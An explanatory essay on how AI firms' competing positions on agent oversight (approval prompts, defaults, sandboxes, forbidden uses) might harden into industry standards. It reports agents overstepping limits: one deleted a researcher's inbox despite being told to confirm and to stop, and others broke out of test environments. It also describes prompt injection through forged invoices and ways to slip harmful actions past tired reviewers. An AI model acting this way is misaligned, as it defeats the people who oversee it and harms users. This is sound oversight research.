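# How AI companies' competing positions on agent oversight become industry standards

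## How a company's position on supervising AI agents can become a rule for everyone

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses actions and carries them out through tools, accounts or devices on someone's behalf. Suppose the owner of a small shop connects one to the shop's mailbox and bank account and types "pay this week's invoices". The agent searches the mail, identifies the invoices, compares the amounts with past orders, sends the money and writes to the suppliers. A chatbot without those connections could only draft the messages to suppliers. A standing order at the bank also moves money without asking, but the owner chose the payee, amount and date in advance.

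The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency whose technical guidance much of American industry uses, draws a similar line. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding", the ordinary software that gives the model its tools. The request covered only systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves. NIST noted that such systems can run "with little to no human oversight".

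That matters for the shop because one of the week's emails may be a forged invoice, or may contain hidden text instructing the agent to pay a different account, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. Even without an attack, the agent may pay the same bill twice.

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, define oversight as the work of supervising agents so that people can recognise failures and address them. In their framework, the owner can steer the agent before it starts, for example by capping payments at $500 and allowing only suppliers already on file. The owner can then monitor and stop the agent while it runs, and audit the log afterwards. They argue that oversight requires a person to have adequate knowledge of what the agent can and cannot do, a sufficient view of what it is doing, real control over it, and the chance to intervene in time. A pop-up asking the owner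 to approve a $1,840 payment to a familiar supplier provides little oversight if the owner cannot see that the account number has changed since last month. Passi and Singh base their argument about what oversight needs on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, and they do not measure how often oversight fails.

AI companies disagree about how much people should supervise agents, and when. A company's *oversight position* is what it says, and builds into its products, about who must supervise an agent, when and how. When OpenAI launched an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control" and promised that the agent would request permission before "actions of consequence". Passi and Singh quote this promise as an example of putting the burden on the user. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took a different view in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*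 (2026). It argued that requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that the better test is whether people can monitor the agent and step in.

Anthropic based this on records from Claude Code, its agent for writing software. Newer users let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. This fits a shift from approving the agent's actions to watching them. But the evidence comes from one product, and the company that sells it drew the conclusion. People can also test software before they use it, which is much harder to do with a bank transfer.

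### Five kinds of rule

Anthropic's view on approvals does not bind anyone else. Whether it ever will depends on what kind of rule it becomes part of, and people use the word "standard" for very different kinds of rules.

A **company policy** governs one company's products, and the company can change it at will. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans would stop asking the user to approve each action and would instead rely on an automated check that blocks actions it classes as dangerous. The change took effect a week later. It changed the *default setting*, the level of oversight customers get without changing anything, and customers could switch back.

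A **de facto standard** is a practice that nearly everyone follows because the market settled on it, without a formal decision. The clearest example for AI agents is the Model Context Protocol, a common method for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic released it in November 2024. Thirteen months later, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had all adopted it, and more than 10,000 active public servers offered tools through it. Anthropic then gave the protocol to a new fund under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source software. The Linux Foundation (2025) listed Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the fund's leading members and called the protocol "the universal standard". The protocol now has a neutral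 owner, but companies still follow it because it is so widely used.

A **consensus standard** is a technical document that a recognised standards body agrees on after open comment. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. National standards bodies commented and voted on the text. Companies are not required to follow it, but those that do can hire an auditor to certify that they comply.

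**Government guidance** comes from a public authority, and organisations face no penalty for ignoring it. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which lists ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which agents act outside their instructions.

**Binding law** carries penalties. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The Act's annex of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants but not paying a shop's invoices, so the same underlying agent can be subject to this requirement in one office and exempt in another.

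### From position to requirement

One company's position can become a rule for everyone without a legislature voting on it. Suppose a company argues publicly that an agent should need a person's approval for any payment above a set sum. It submits that argument to the drafters of a standard, just as dozens of firms submitted comments when NIST asked about agent security in early 2026. The drafters may adopt the proposal, soften it or leave it out. Suppose they adopt it, and a year later someone else's agent, running without an approval step, sends $40,000 to a fraudster. The victim sues, and the victim's lawyer asks why the defendant skipped a precaution that NIST recommends. The court can then use the recommendation as a written measure of reasonable care. A city government buying agents copies the recommendation into its contract, and an insurer asks about it on the application form and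 declines to cover applicants who don't follow it.

Writing for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, Wallsten and Lam (2026) argue in *Securing AI Agent Systems* that "voluntary frameworks rarely stay voluntary in effect." They expect a published NIST standard to become the benchmark for reasonable diligence in negligence suits, and expect federal purchasing requirements and insurers' underwriting criteria to adopt it too. After that, they argue, conforming is optional in name only, and any advantage the standard gives some firms over others is locked in. Other firms have to build to the design NIST chooses, so companies have a reason to fight over what a voluntary standard says.

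The argument is plausible but thinly supported. Wallsten and Lam make it in a few sentences and cite no judgment, contract or insurance policy that has treated an AI framework this way. The law firm Pillsbury makes a similar informed forecast but hedges more. It expects that NIST's work on agents may influence procurement requirements, buyers' checks on vendors and, potentially, what supervisors expect of regulated firms.

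Texas supplies firmer evidence because its legislature wrote the connection into law. The state's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* provisions took effect on 1 January 2026. As DLA Piper (2025) explained, they offer a defence to a company from which the state's attorney general seeks a penalty or an injunction. The defence refers to substantial compliance with NIST's risk profile for generative AI, or with another recognised framework, together with an internal review process. NIST's profile, which has no legal force at the federal level, therefore has some in Texas. That force is limited, because the provision protects companies that comply but puts no duty on the rest, and a company that finds NIST's text too demanding can look for a less demanding recognised framework.

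Wallsten and Lam caution that the firms commenting to NIST sell many different things, including models, identity systems, cloud services and monitoring tools, and that no single layer of the market is concentrated enough for one firm's preferences to define the framework. That seems right, but while this variety protects against one firm's design becoming the standard unnoticed, it does much less against a preference that most of the industry shares. The trade associations in the same proceeding asked almost unanimously for guidance that is voluntary and not prescriptive.

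A company's position can fail to become a rule at any stage. Drafters can reject it or turn a proposed duty into a suggestion. A company that wants no rule on approvals, however, gets its way if the drafters write nothing about them, since a court, buyer or insurer then has no text on approvals to rely on. Silence therefore tends to favour companies that want looser oversight, although a court can still decide for itself that reasonable care required an approval step.

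An industry standard may also fail to change practice at later stages, for reasons that depend on who is using it. In American negligence law, a standard is evidence of reasonable care, but a jury may still find that the case called for more care or less. A government buyer can leave the recommendation out of its contract or include a term that contradicts it. An insurer that does not trust its own estimate of the risk may exclude all losses caused by AI, which leaves no coverage to make conditional on oversight. Even a customer with a clear duty to supervise an agent may click "approve" without reading.

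### Three meanings of "prevail"

Whether a strict position has prevailed thus depends on whether "prevailed" means written down, required, or followed, since any of these can happen without the others.

The Model Context Protocol shows that a company's position can enter a shared standard without becoming a requirement. Model Context Protocol (2024), the original version, published in November 2024 while Anthropic still owned the protocol, states that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" able to refuse the use of a tool. The protocol has since changed owner, but the sentence remains in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the version dated 28 July 2026, so Anthropic's strict wording is now part of a standard that its main rivals share. In technical specifications, however, MUST marks an absolute requirement, while SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for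 good reason. Under the same text, servers MUST check the inputs they receive and limit how often a tool runs, but applications only SHOULD ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, and the protocol "does not mandate any specific user interaction model". A developer with a reason for never asking can therefore still follow the protocol. Ten days after the date on that version, Anthropic announced that Claude Code would by default stop asking users for confirmation.

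A rule is *required* when somebody can penalize those who ignore it, for example through a fine, a damages award, a lost contract or a refused claim. Even a statute may not meet this definition at first. The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, and its duties for the high-risk uses listed in its annex, including human oversight, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for those uses as 2 December 2027. Until then, no regulator can enforce the Act's binding rule on human oversight against a system on that list.

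The best figures on whether people follow an oversight rule come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Under the old default, a person had to approve each action. Users approved 97% of the requests, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the permission checks bypassed entirely. The 97% is weak evidence on its own, because most requests probably concerned harmless commands that deserved approval. The 25% is stronger evidence, because nobody was approving actions in those sessions. Anthropic published both figures to justify dropping the prompts, so it would be useful to have the same figures from other companies. Still, they show that users had stopped following a strict default in a large share of sessions.

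Customers can also adopt human oversight before anything requires it. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that 73% of the actions agents took through its developer service had a human in the loop in some way, presumably because the customer chose to in most cases. The true share is probably lower, because the model that classified the records sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none.

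Whether the stricter rule wins therefore depends on the dimension of oversight, the customers and the route by which the rule spreads. One rule is stricter than another if it requires more supervision, or forbids more, on a named dimension. The dimension has to be named because a single change can make oversight stricter on one dimension and looser on another. Claude Code's new default, for example, requires less supervision from the user but blocks the agent from sending code or passwords to outsiders, which a user clicking through prompts might have allowed. Anthropic switched individuals and teams to this default in August but at first made it opt-in for large enterprise customers. The route matters because a rule that reaches a hospital through its insurer may never reach a hobbyist who has no insurer.

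## What makes an oversight position strict or loose

Arguments about how strictly to supervise agents mostly concern five questions: how often a person must approve actions, what the default setting is, whether something outside the model enforces the limits, which uses the company forbids outright, and who outside the company may test or audit.

### Five dimensions

Positions on approval range from strict *per-action approval*, where a person must agree before each action or each action of a listed kind, to loose *monitoring with intervention*, where the agent acts without asking while people or software watch and can stop it. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes intermediate settings that let a user mark each type of action as always allowed, needing approval or blocked. For example, an agent can read a calendar freely but has to ask before it sends an invitation. Users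 can also approve a whole plan once instead of every step. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, the major agent platforms have converged on agents that can pause before consequential actions and resume only after a recorded human decision.

The default setting matters most for customers who never change it, but many do. Anthropic reported that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer's operating system. The strict default presumably still applied to much of what the other 38% did.

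The third dimension is *enforcement outside the model*, which covers limits that ordinary software or hardware imposes and the agent cannot waive. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. An account without permission to delete would have prevented this whether or not the agent followed her instructions. Claude Code's automated check is a borderline case because the agent cannot waive it, but the check is itself an AI model that can misjudge.

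Forbidden uses are purposes the company does not allow under any amount of supervision, such as selecting targets for weapons. They differ from blocked actions, which customers can often get around. For example, Claude Code's check never approves sending secrets to outsiders, but a user can switch the check off or run the command by hand.

Outside scrutiny is harder to grade, because a company can be strict on access, for example, but loose on choice of question or freedom to publish. In a filing to NIST, Anthropic (2026) said that the agency's AI centre had tested several Claude models before release under a voluntary agreement. Anthropic has also let three outside research institutions design their own studies of Claude usage data. When the research organisation METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, the terms were strict on access but considerably looser on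 publication, because METR had high access but Anthropic could redact anything non-public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative.

### A company that is strict and loose at once

In a hypothetical example, Company A argues against approving every step but refuses to let anyone use its agents for weapons targeting or mass surveillance. Its rival, Company B, requires approval of every action and sells to anyone for any lawful purpose.

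| Dimension | Company A | Company B | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Irreversible actions only | Every action | B |
| Default setting | Automated check, few prompts | Prompts switched on | B |
| Enforcement outside the model | Agent confined to a closed environment | Customer decides | A |
| Forbidden uses | Weapons targeting, mass surveillance | None beyond the law | A |
| Outside testing | Government testers before release | Government testers before release | Equal |

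One company is stricter overall only if it is at least as strict on all five dimensions and stricter on at least one. Neither company meets that test, so ranking them requires deciding which dimensions matter more, and that depends on whom the rule is supposed to protect. Approval mainly protects the customer from the agent's mistakes. It does little for someone the customer uses the agent to spy on, because the official who clicks "approve" wants the search to go ahead. A ban on surveillance protects that person but does nothing for a shop whose agent pays a forged invoice. Company A's refusals and Company B's approval prompts therefore can't substitute for each other, and A still has weak protection against mistakes while B still sells to anyone.

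Approval and enforcement outside the model can partly replace each other. Anthropic argued in its filing that a tighter perimeter lets an agent operate more freely inside it, while an open environment depends more on approving each action. A company that requires few approvals may be careless, or it may rely more on enforcement outside the model.

### What people do when an agent asks

More approval would still mean more safety if people judged each request well. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* gives some reason to doubt that they can keep doing so, since it reports that experienced users approve less and interrupt more. Anthropic also had Claude classify 998,481 individual tool uses from its service for developers. A person was involved in some way in 87% of those serving the simplest goals but only 67% of those serving complex ones, probably because people don't want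 to approve a long series of steps one by one.

Anthropic reads the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. That seems partly right, but people can interrupt an agent without catching a dangerous action. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Anthropic's list has no separate item for preventing harm, though some of the corrections may have prevented it.

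A later Anthropic experiment directly measured how often people catch harmful commands. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study, and partway through each session it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline that fits *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the testers weren't risking their own code and Anthropic was again arguing for removing the prompts.

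The automated check also did worse on real cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and warns that it should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

Human approval did better in Yan's independent study. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a scripted agent through an 18-action day, in which seven actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. A second group reviewed only the ten actions that an AI model had flagged, which included all seven overreaching ones, and blocked 53.9% of the seven. A third group wrote standing rules in advance and blocked about 40%. They mostly chose "ask me" as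 their rule, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

Yan's participants may have done so much better than Anthropic's testers because Yan's prompts described each consequence in plain words, while a shell command can hide what it does. This explanation is likelier than fatigue, which can't be the main reason because the testers caught only about 17% even when they were fresh. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files, supports the explanation. User review played a part in 105 of the reports. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. A prompt to run an installation script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

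Sometimes even a clear prompt isn't enough, because the harm comes from a sequence of actions. As *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. For example, saving a customer list to a shared folder is harmless until a later step makes the folder public.

*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without looking for evidence against it, also affects review of finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. In 71 tasks, the agent's code passed the visible checks but contained a hidden defect, and participants fixed only 28 of these defects. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They caught 12 of 24 defects when the agent had visibly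 failed on the task just before, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly since its visible failure. These samples are small, but they suggest that a single success may be enough to make people less vigilant.

Better displays of an agent's work give overseers only limited help. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 people a redesigned record of an agent's work. The participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

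Human supervision still helps. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested manipulative website designs and found that people were less likely to fall for them in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an agent. Yan's participants also stopped more than half of the unwanted actions. But the evidence counts against assuming that each additional approval adds the same amount of safety.

### When fewer approvals stop more harm

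A worked example with assumed numbers shows when cutting approvals helps. An agent takes 400 actions a day, and 1 in 1,000 is harmful, which makes 40 harmful actions in 100 days. A reviewer who has to approve all 400 each day gets tired and catches 30% of the harmful ones, stopping 12 and letting 28 through.

If a filter passes on 80% of the harmful actions and a small number of harmless ones, and lets everything else run, the reviewer has far fewer actions to check. The reviewer stays alert and catches 90% of the harmful actions that arrive. The share stopped is 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72, so about 29 of the 40 harmful actions are stopped and 11 get through. That is more than twice as many stopped as without the filter.

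The result depends on the filter. If *f* is the share of harmful actions it passes on, the filter does better than full review only when

*f* × 0.90 > 0.30, that is, when *f* is more than one third.

If a filter finds only one harmful action in four and a fresh reviewer catches 90% of those, together they stop 0.25 × 0.90 = 22.5% of the harm, which is worse than the tired reviewer's 30%. To break even, the filter must find a share of harmful actions equal to the tired reviewer's catch rate divided by the fresh reviewer's, so it has to be better when people are better at reviewing everything.

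Yan's results show how much depends on the gap between tired and fresh reviewers. The flagging model sent every overreaching action to the reviewer, so *f* was 1, but people with ten prompts caught slightly fewer of these actions than people with 18. Dividing 59.6 by 53.9 gives a break-even point above 1, which no filter can reach. The difference between the groups may well be chance, and 18 prompts in about ten minutes is a much lighter load than 400 a day. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a shorter queue will produce a reviewer who catches 90% of bad actions.

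The filter must also let most harmless actions through, or the reviewer will still get tired. If it flagged half of them, about 200 prompts a day would remain. Anthropic's engineers reported that their check wrongly stopped 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by employees. At that rate, the reviewer in this example would see fewer than two unnecessary prompts a day.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a similar trade-off with 125 deliberately difficult agent actions and a reviewer whose reliability falls once the workload passes a set capacity. The safest policy sent 64% to 72% of actions to the reviewer, depending on that capacity. With the highest capacity tested, 22% of dangerous actions got through under the safest policy and 39% when the reviewer saw everything. Turan did not measure human reviewers, and the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. The simulation still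 shows how an attacker can exploit strict approval by hiding one malicious action among many routine requests. When the policy sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions were enough for the attack to succeed 40% of the time.

The example also counts every harmful action equally. A filter that catches 80% of them but misses the rare deletion of a company's database could allow more damage than a tired reviewer would. This is a good reason to require approval for irreversible actions whether or not the filter flags them.

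### Longer tasks and unreliable agents

Oversight could also rest on the agent asking for help when it is unsure. Anthropic told NIST that Claude asks for clarification on 16.4% of turns in the most complex tasks, more than twice the rate in the simplest. Anthropic acknowledged that this does not show Claude asks at the right moments.

Researchers at Princeton found reason for doubt. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) summarises tests of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in over 500 benchmark runs. The researchers used twelve measures, which they grouped under four questions:

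- Consistency: does the agent do the same thing when it repeats a task under the same conditions?
- Robustness: does it cope with reworded instructions, changed data formats and failing tools?
- Predictability: does its stated confidence match how often it succeeds, and separate its successes from its failures?
- Safety: how often does it break set limits, and how bad are the consequences?

They ran each task five times, because a single success may be luck. Accuracy rose steadily across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only marginally. On open-ended tasks, the models got no better at telling their likely successes from their likely failures. The underlying paper, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), gives the number of models as 15 and likewise reports only small gains in reliability.

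People can't rely on an agent to ask for help if it can't tell when it is about to fail. The Princeton researchers therefore set a higher standard for agents that act alone than for agents whose work someone checks first. They argued that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable without supervision. Companies have since released stronger models, so the scores are probably out of date. The advice to retest after each update still applies, because the researchers found that newer models are not always more reliable.

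Agents are working for longer. Anthropic found that the very longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. METR tracks how demanding a task a model can handle by its *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. In February 2026, Anthropic cited METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have probably passed that figure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, describes abilities that are also becoming harder to measure.

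A time horizon does not measure how many approvals a task would need, but a rough estimate is possible. If an agent takes 20 actions for each hour of skilled human work and a person needs 20 seconds to judge each one, a five-hour task produces 100 prompts and about half an hour of reading, which is tedious but possible. A task ten times as long would produce 1,000 prompts and more than five hours of reading. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would take far less time. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible, which would leave about eight prompts out of 1,000, provided that those actions could be reliably recognised.

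Agents may manage only much shorter tasks on real work than in tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the test tasks are self-contained and well specified, unlike most jobs. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that horizons extrapolated from METR's measure, at an 80% success rate, were 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the figure from Google's. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that METR's estimate of how fast horizons double held up well but that the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It is therefore hard to predict when approving every step will become impractical, though this will probably happen sooner for software than for less tidy work. Because a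 time horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time, someone still has to check the result.

### Loosening in stages

*Graduated oversight* loosens supervision in stages as a record of safe use builds up, or tightens it as the stakes rise. Anthropic told NIST that it first released Claude in Chrome, its web-browsing agent, to about a thousand subscribers, and built further safeguards before opening it to all paying users. Those stages widened access to the agent, but stages can also reduce the supervision itself. Suppose a regulator lets an AI system prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

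The stages loosen only the approval dimension. A separate limit confines the system to a short list of topical treatments, which keeps the likely harm from a wrong decision small. That makes reviewing decisions afterward easier to defend than it would be for a bank transfer or a course of opioids.

If the physician finds no serious errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 cases without a serious error, that upper limit falls to about 0.6%. Both figures assume that the cases are independent and that the physician notices every error. A physician who noticed only 30% of errors, like the tired reviewer in the worked example, could find none in 100 cases even if the true rate were as high as 10%. One remedy would be to occasionally slip known errors into the queue, much as Anthropic did with its testers, and measure how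 many the physician catches.

A record of safe use also applies only to the version of the system that produced it. If the developer replaced the underlying model after the 500th patient, a weekly sample would give little protection against new kinds of error, and the Princeton findings suggest returning at least partway to the earlier stages.

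## What the leading companies say and what their products do

Wallsten and Lam counted more than 80 substantive comments that NIST received in March 2026 on securing AI agents. The companies were all answering the same questions, which makes them easier to compare. NIST asked about security, so they wrote mostly about approval and enforcement outside the model. Their views on forbidden uses and binding rules appear largely in other sources.

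### What the companies told NIST

Anthropic argued against requiring a person to approve every step, writing that this removes much of the efficiency and that the person "might as well do the task directly". It wanted people to set the direction, review the results and step in when something goes wrong. It still called per-action approval an important backstop, but wanted people to focus more on the agent's plan and on actions that are hard to undo.

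Figures from Claude Code give some support to reviewing plans. Vonk (2026) reports in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but only 3% of requests to approve a single action. People seem to read the plans. However, a user may reject a plan just to improve it, so the gap doesn't show that reviewing plans catches more harm than reviewing single actions.

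Anthropic conceded to NIST that the damage from a failure depends mainly on the software that runs the agent and the environment around it, and that no model will ever resist every attack. But it also gave an example of behavior that limits outside the model would probably not prevent. An agent with no access to the personnel system works out employees' salaries from budgets and offer letters that it has permission to read. A sandbox (a closed environment for running software) would not stop the agent, because it never crosses a boundary.

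Anthropic wanted the government to focus on measurement, testing and sharing information, and it opposed mandated designs. It asked NIST to be most cautious about standards for what it called the product layer, where controls depend on how a particular product works. That layer includes approval prompts and default settings, on which companies' oversight positions differ most.

Amazon's starting point was stricter. *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, a summary by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, of its own filing, says that a person should make the final decision when an agent is about to change valuable production data, start a financial transaction or send sensitive information outside. Under that rule, the shop owner would approve every invoice payment. The company using the agent would record what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened. If the record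 was good, it would loosen supervision for one type of operation at a time, and it would tighten supervision again if later results were worse. Some limits would probably stay for the foreseeable future.

AWS also wanted a "security box" around the agent, made of ordinary software that applies fixed rules to every tool the agent uses. Like Anthropic, it warned about too many approval prompts, and it added that reflexive approval shifts liability onto people who have been set up to fail. The two companies differ mainly on what should happen before there is evidence. AWS would have a person decide at first and loosen that control later, while Anthropic now starts most Claude Code users with an automated check and lets them choose manual approval.

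Perplexity, which sells AI search and general-purpose agents, took a position between these two. Its filing, *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), called for at least one layer of control that does not depend on a language model's reasoning, such as a list of permitted tools or a limit on how often an agent can move money. It also suggested that users set a risk threshold and that the agent ask for approval only when an action exceeds it. But if the agent's own model estimates the risk, an attacker who misleads the model may also avoid the request for approval. Perplexity presented the threshold as a direction for research. It also asked NIST for a reference design that companies could use as a checklist, which is more specific guidance than Anthropic seemed to want.

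Wallsten and Lam briefly summarise several other filings. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, wanted each agent to run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. It objected to containers, a lighter form of isolation, because they share the core of the host's operating system, so a flaw there could let an agent escape. Google asked for benchmarks designed for agents. Microsoft, like Amazon, wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks. It also agreed with Anthropic that the government's definition of a security incident does not fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

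OpenAI and Salesforce also filed, but Wallsten and Lam don't attribute a particular recommendation to either. OpenAI's later actions mostly concern its own development work. *Tech giants raise the AI safety bar* (Gibson, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI withheld a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not consider the model secure enough. OpenAI also published guidelines for training advanced models, covering containment, monitoring, audits and the option to pause. Those measures are strict, but they don't cover when a customer should have a person approve an agent's actions. OpenAI's products are a better guide to that.

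### Meta, NVIDIA and Microsoft

Meta published its "Agents Rule of Two" in October 2025. Until models can reliably resist prompt injection, the rule allows an agent no more than two of three properties in one session: processing input that may be untrustworthy, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three requires supervision by a person or another reliable check.

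The shop's agent has all three, because it reads email from strangers, has access to the bank account and sends money. Meta's rule would therefore require supervision, though not necessarily the owner's approval of each payment. The rule is easy to apply, but it is aimed at prompt injection, so it would not require supervision of an agent that handles only trusted documents, even though that agent could still pay the same bill twice.

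Meta can be fairly strict about how engineers should build an agent, but it has been much less willing to accept outside rules that would bind it. In July 2025 it refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, arguing that the code went beyond the AI Act. That September it set up a political group to support state candidates friendly to the AI industry.

The chip maker NVIDIA wants to put enforcement as far from the agent as possible. It launched its Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September 2026, after agents at several AI companies broke out of their test environments. NVIDIA (2026) compares the platform to a web browser, which protects users by isolating each page rather than trusting its author.

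The platform has two main parts, OpenShell and Sentry. OpenShell is open-source software that runs the agent in a sandbox. It denies access by default and grants only the permissions the task needs, and the agent's output cannot change those rules. Sentry monitors the agent from a separate chip, the BlueField-4, which handles a computer's network traffic. In NVIDIA's largest systems, that chip sits on the only path between the agent's machine and the AI model, so an agent that escaped its sandbox would still have to pass through it. According to Gibson, Sentry can stop such an agent within milliseconds.

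This design has the strictest enforcement outside the model of any in the group, but its speed helps only if the agent breaks a rule. Sentry could stop an agent that tried to open a forbidden database, but it probably wouldn't stop the agent that inferred salaries from permitted documents. NVIDIA also relies on more than hardware, since one of its principles is that an agent should gain authority only as observers can see more of its reasoning. In the debate about the pace of agent development, NVIDIA called for faster safety research rather than a slowdown. According to Kanchwala in *'People Need To Have Confidence In AI'*, more than 100 partners, including Microsoft and Cisco, joined the launch.

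Microsoft went further on binding rules. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft also wants governments to limit how autonomously AI may carry out AI research, with stronger limits as the risk grows. It wants each agent to have its own identity, an accountable owner, a defined purpose and only the permissions its task requires. It says high-consequence systems should also have an externally controlled "safety brake" that can pause, isolate or shut them down.

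This shifts the emphasis of Microsoft's March request that NIST build on existing frameworks, but doesn't reverse it. Microsoft explicitly wants a law for testing. Its executive summary says agents *should* have identities, permissions and brakes, without clearly asking for a law that requires them. Even if governments adopted the testing proposal in full, the shop owner's agent could still run without asking for approval if the underlying model had passed its tests.

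### What the products do by default

Anthropic has documented its change of default in the most detail. In March, Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces approval prompts with an automated check, was still optional. In August it became the default for individuals and teams, and Anthropic planned to extend that default within about a month to large companies and to customers who use Claude through cloud providers. By 23 November, *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* (Ganglani, 2026) described auto mode as the default on every plan.

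One strict default remains for some runs described in *Permission modes*, part of the documentation for Anthropic's product. These runs start in manual mode and block any action that needs approval unless the developer has allowed it in advance or set up a way to answer approval requests. They appear to be runs that other software launches, where nobody may be present to approve actions.

The table compares Claude Code with three other agents. The OpenAI and Google entries come from those companies' 2025 documentation and launch announcements, so they show how each company designed its oversight, not which company is strictest in December 2026.

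| Agent | Default setting | What asks for approval | How to change it | Change since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic, November 2026) | An automated check screens actions | Few routine actions; manual mode asks before commands and edits | Users can switch modes with a keystroke; administrators can disable auto mode or the mode that skips prompts | Asked by default until August 2026 |
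| Codex (OpenAI, late 2025) | Works freely inside the project folder, without network access | Working outside the folder or using the network | Users can choose read-only mode, or remove both the prompts and the sandbox | Asked before each edit and most commands at its April 2025 launch |
| ChatGPT agent mode (OpenAI, July 2025) | Works alone but pauses before consequential actions | Purchases, for example; users must watch some tasks, such as sending email | Users can interrupt, take over or stop the task | New in July 2025 |
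| Gemini CLI (Google, mid-2025) | Asks first | File changes and shell commands | A "yolo" option approves everything | New in June 2025 |

Codex and Claude Code both began by asking permission for nearly every action and later stopped, with Codex changing first. Codex replaced the prompts with a sandbox enforced by the operating system, while Claude Code's auto mode uses an AI model to judge each action. The sandbox is more predictable, but inside the project folder it can't tell a good edit from a disastrous one, which the AI model can do, though it sometimes makes mistakes.

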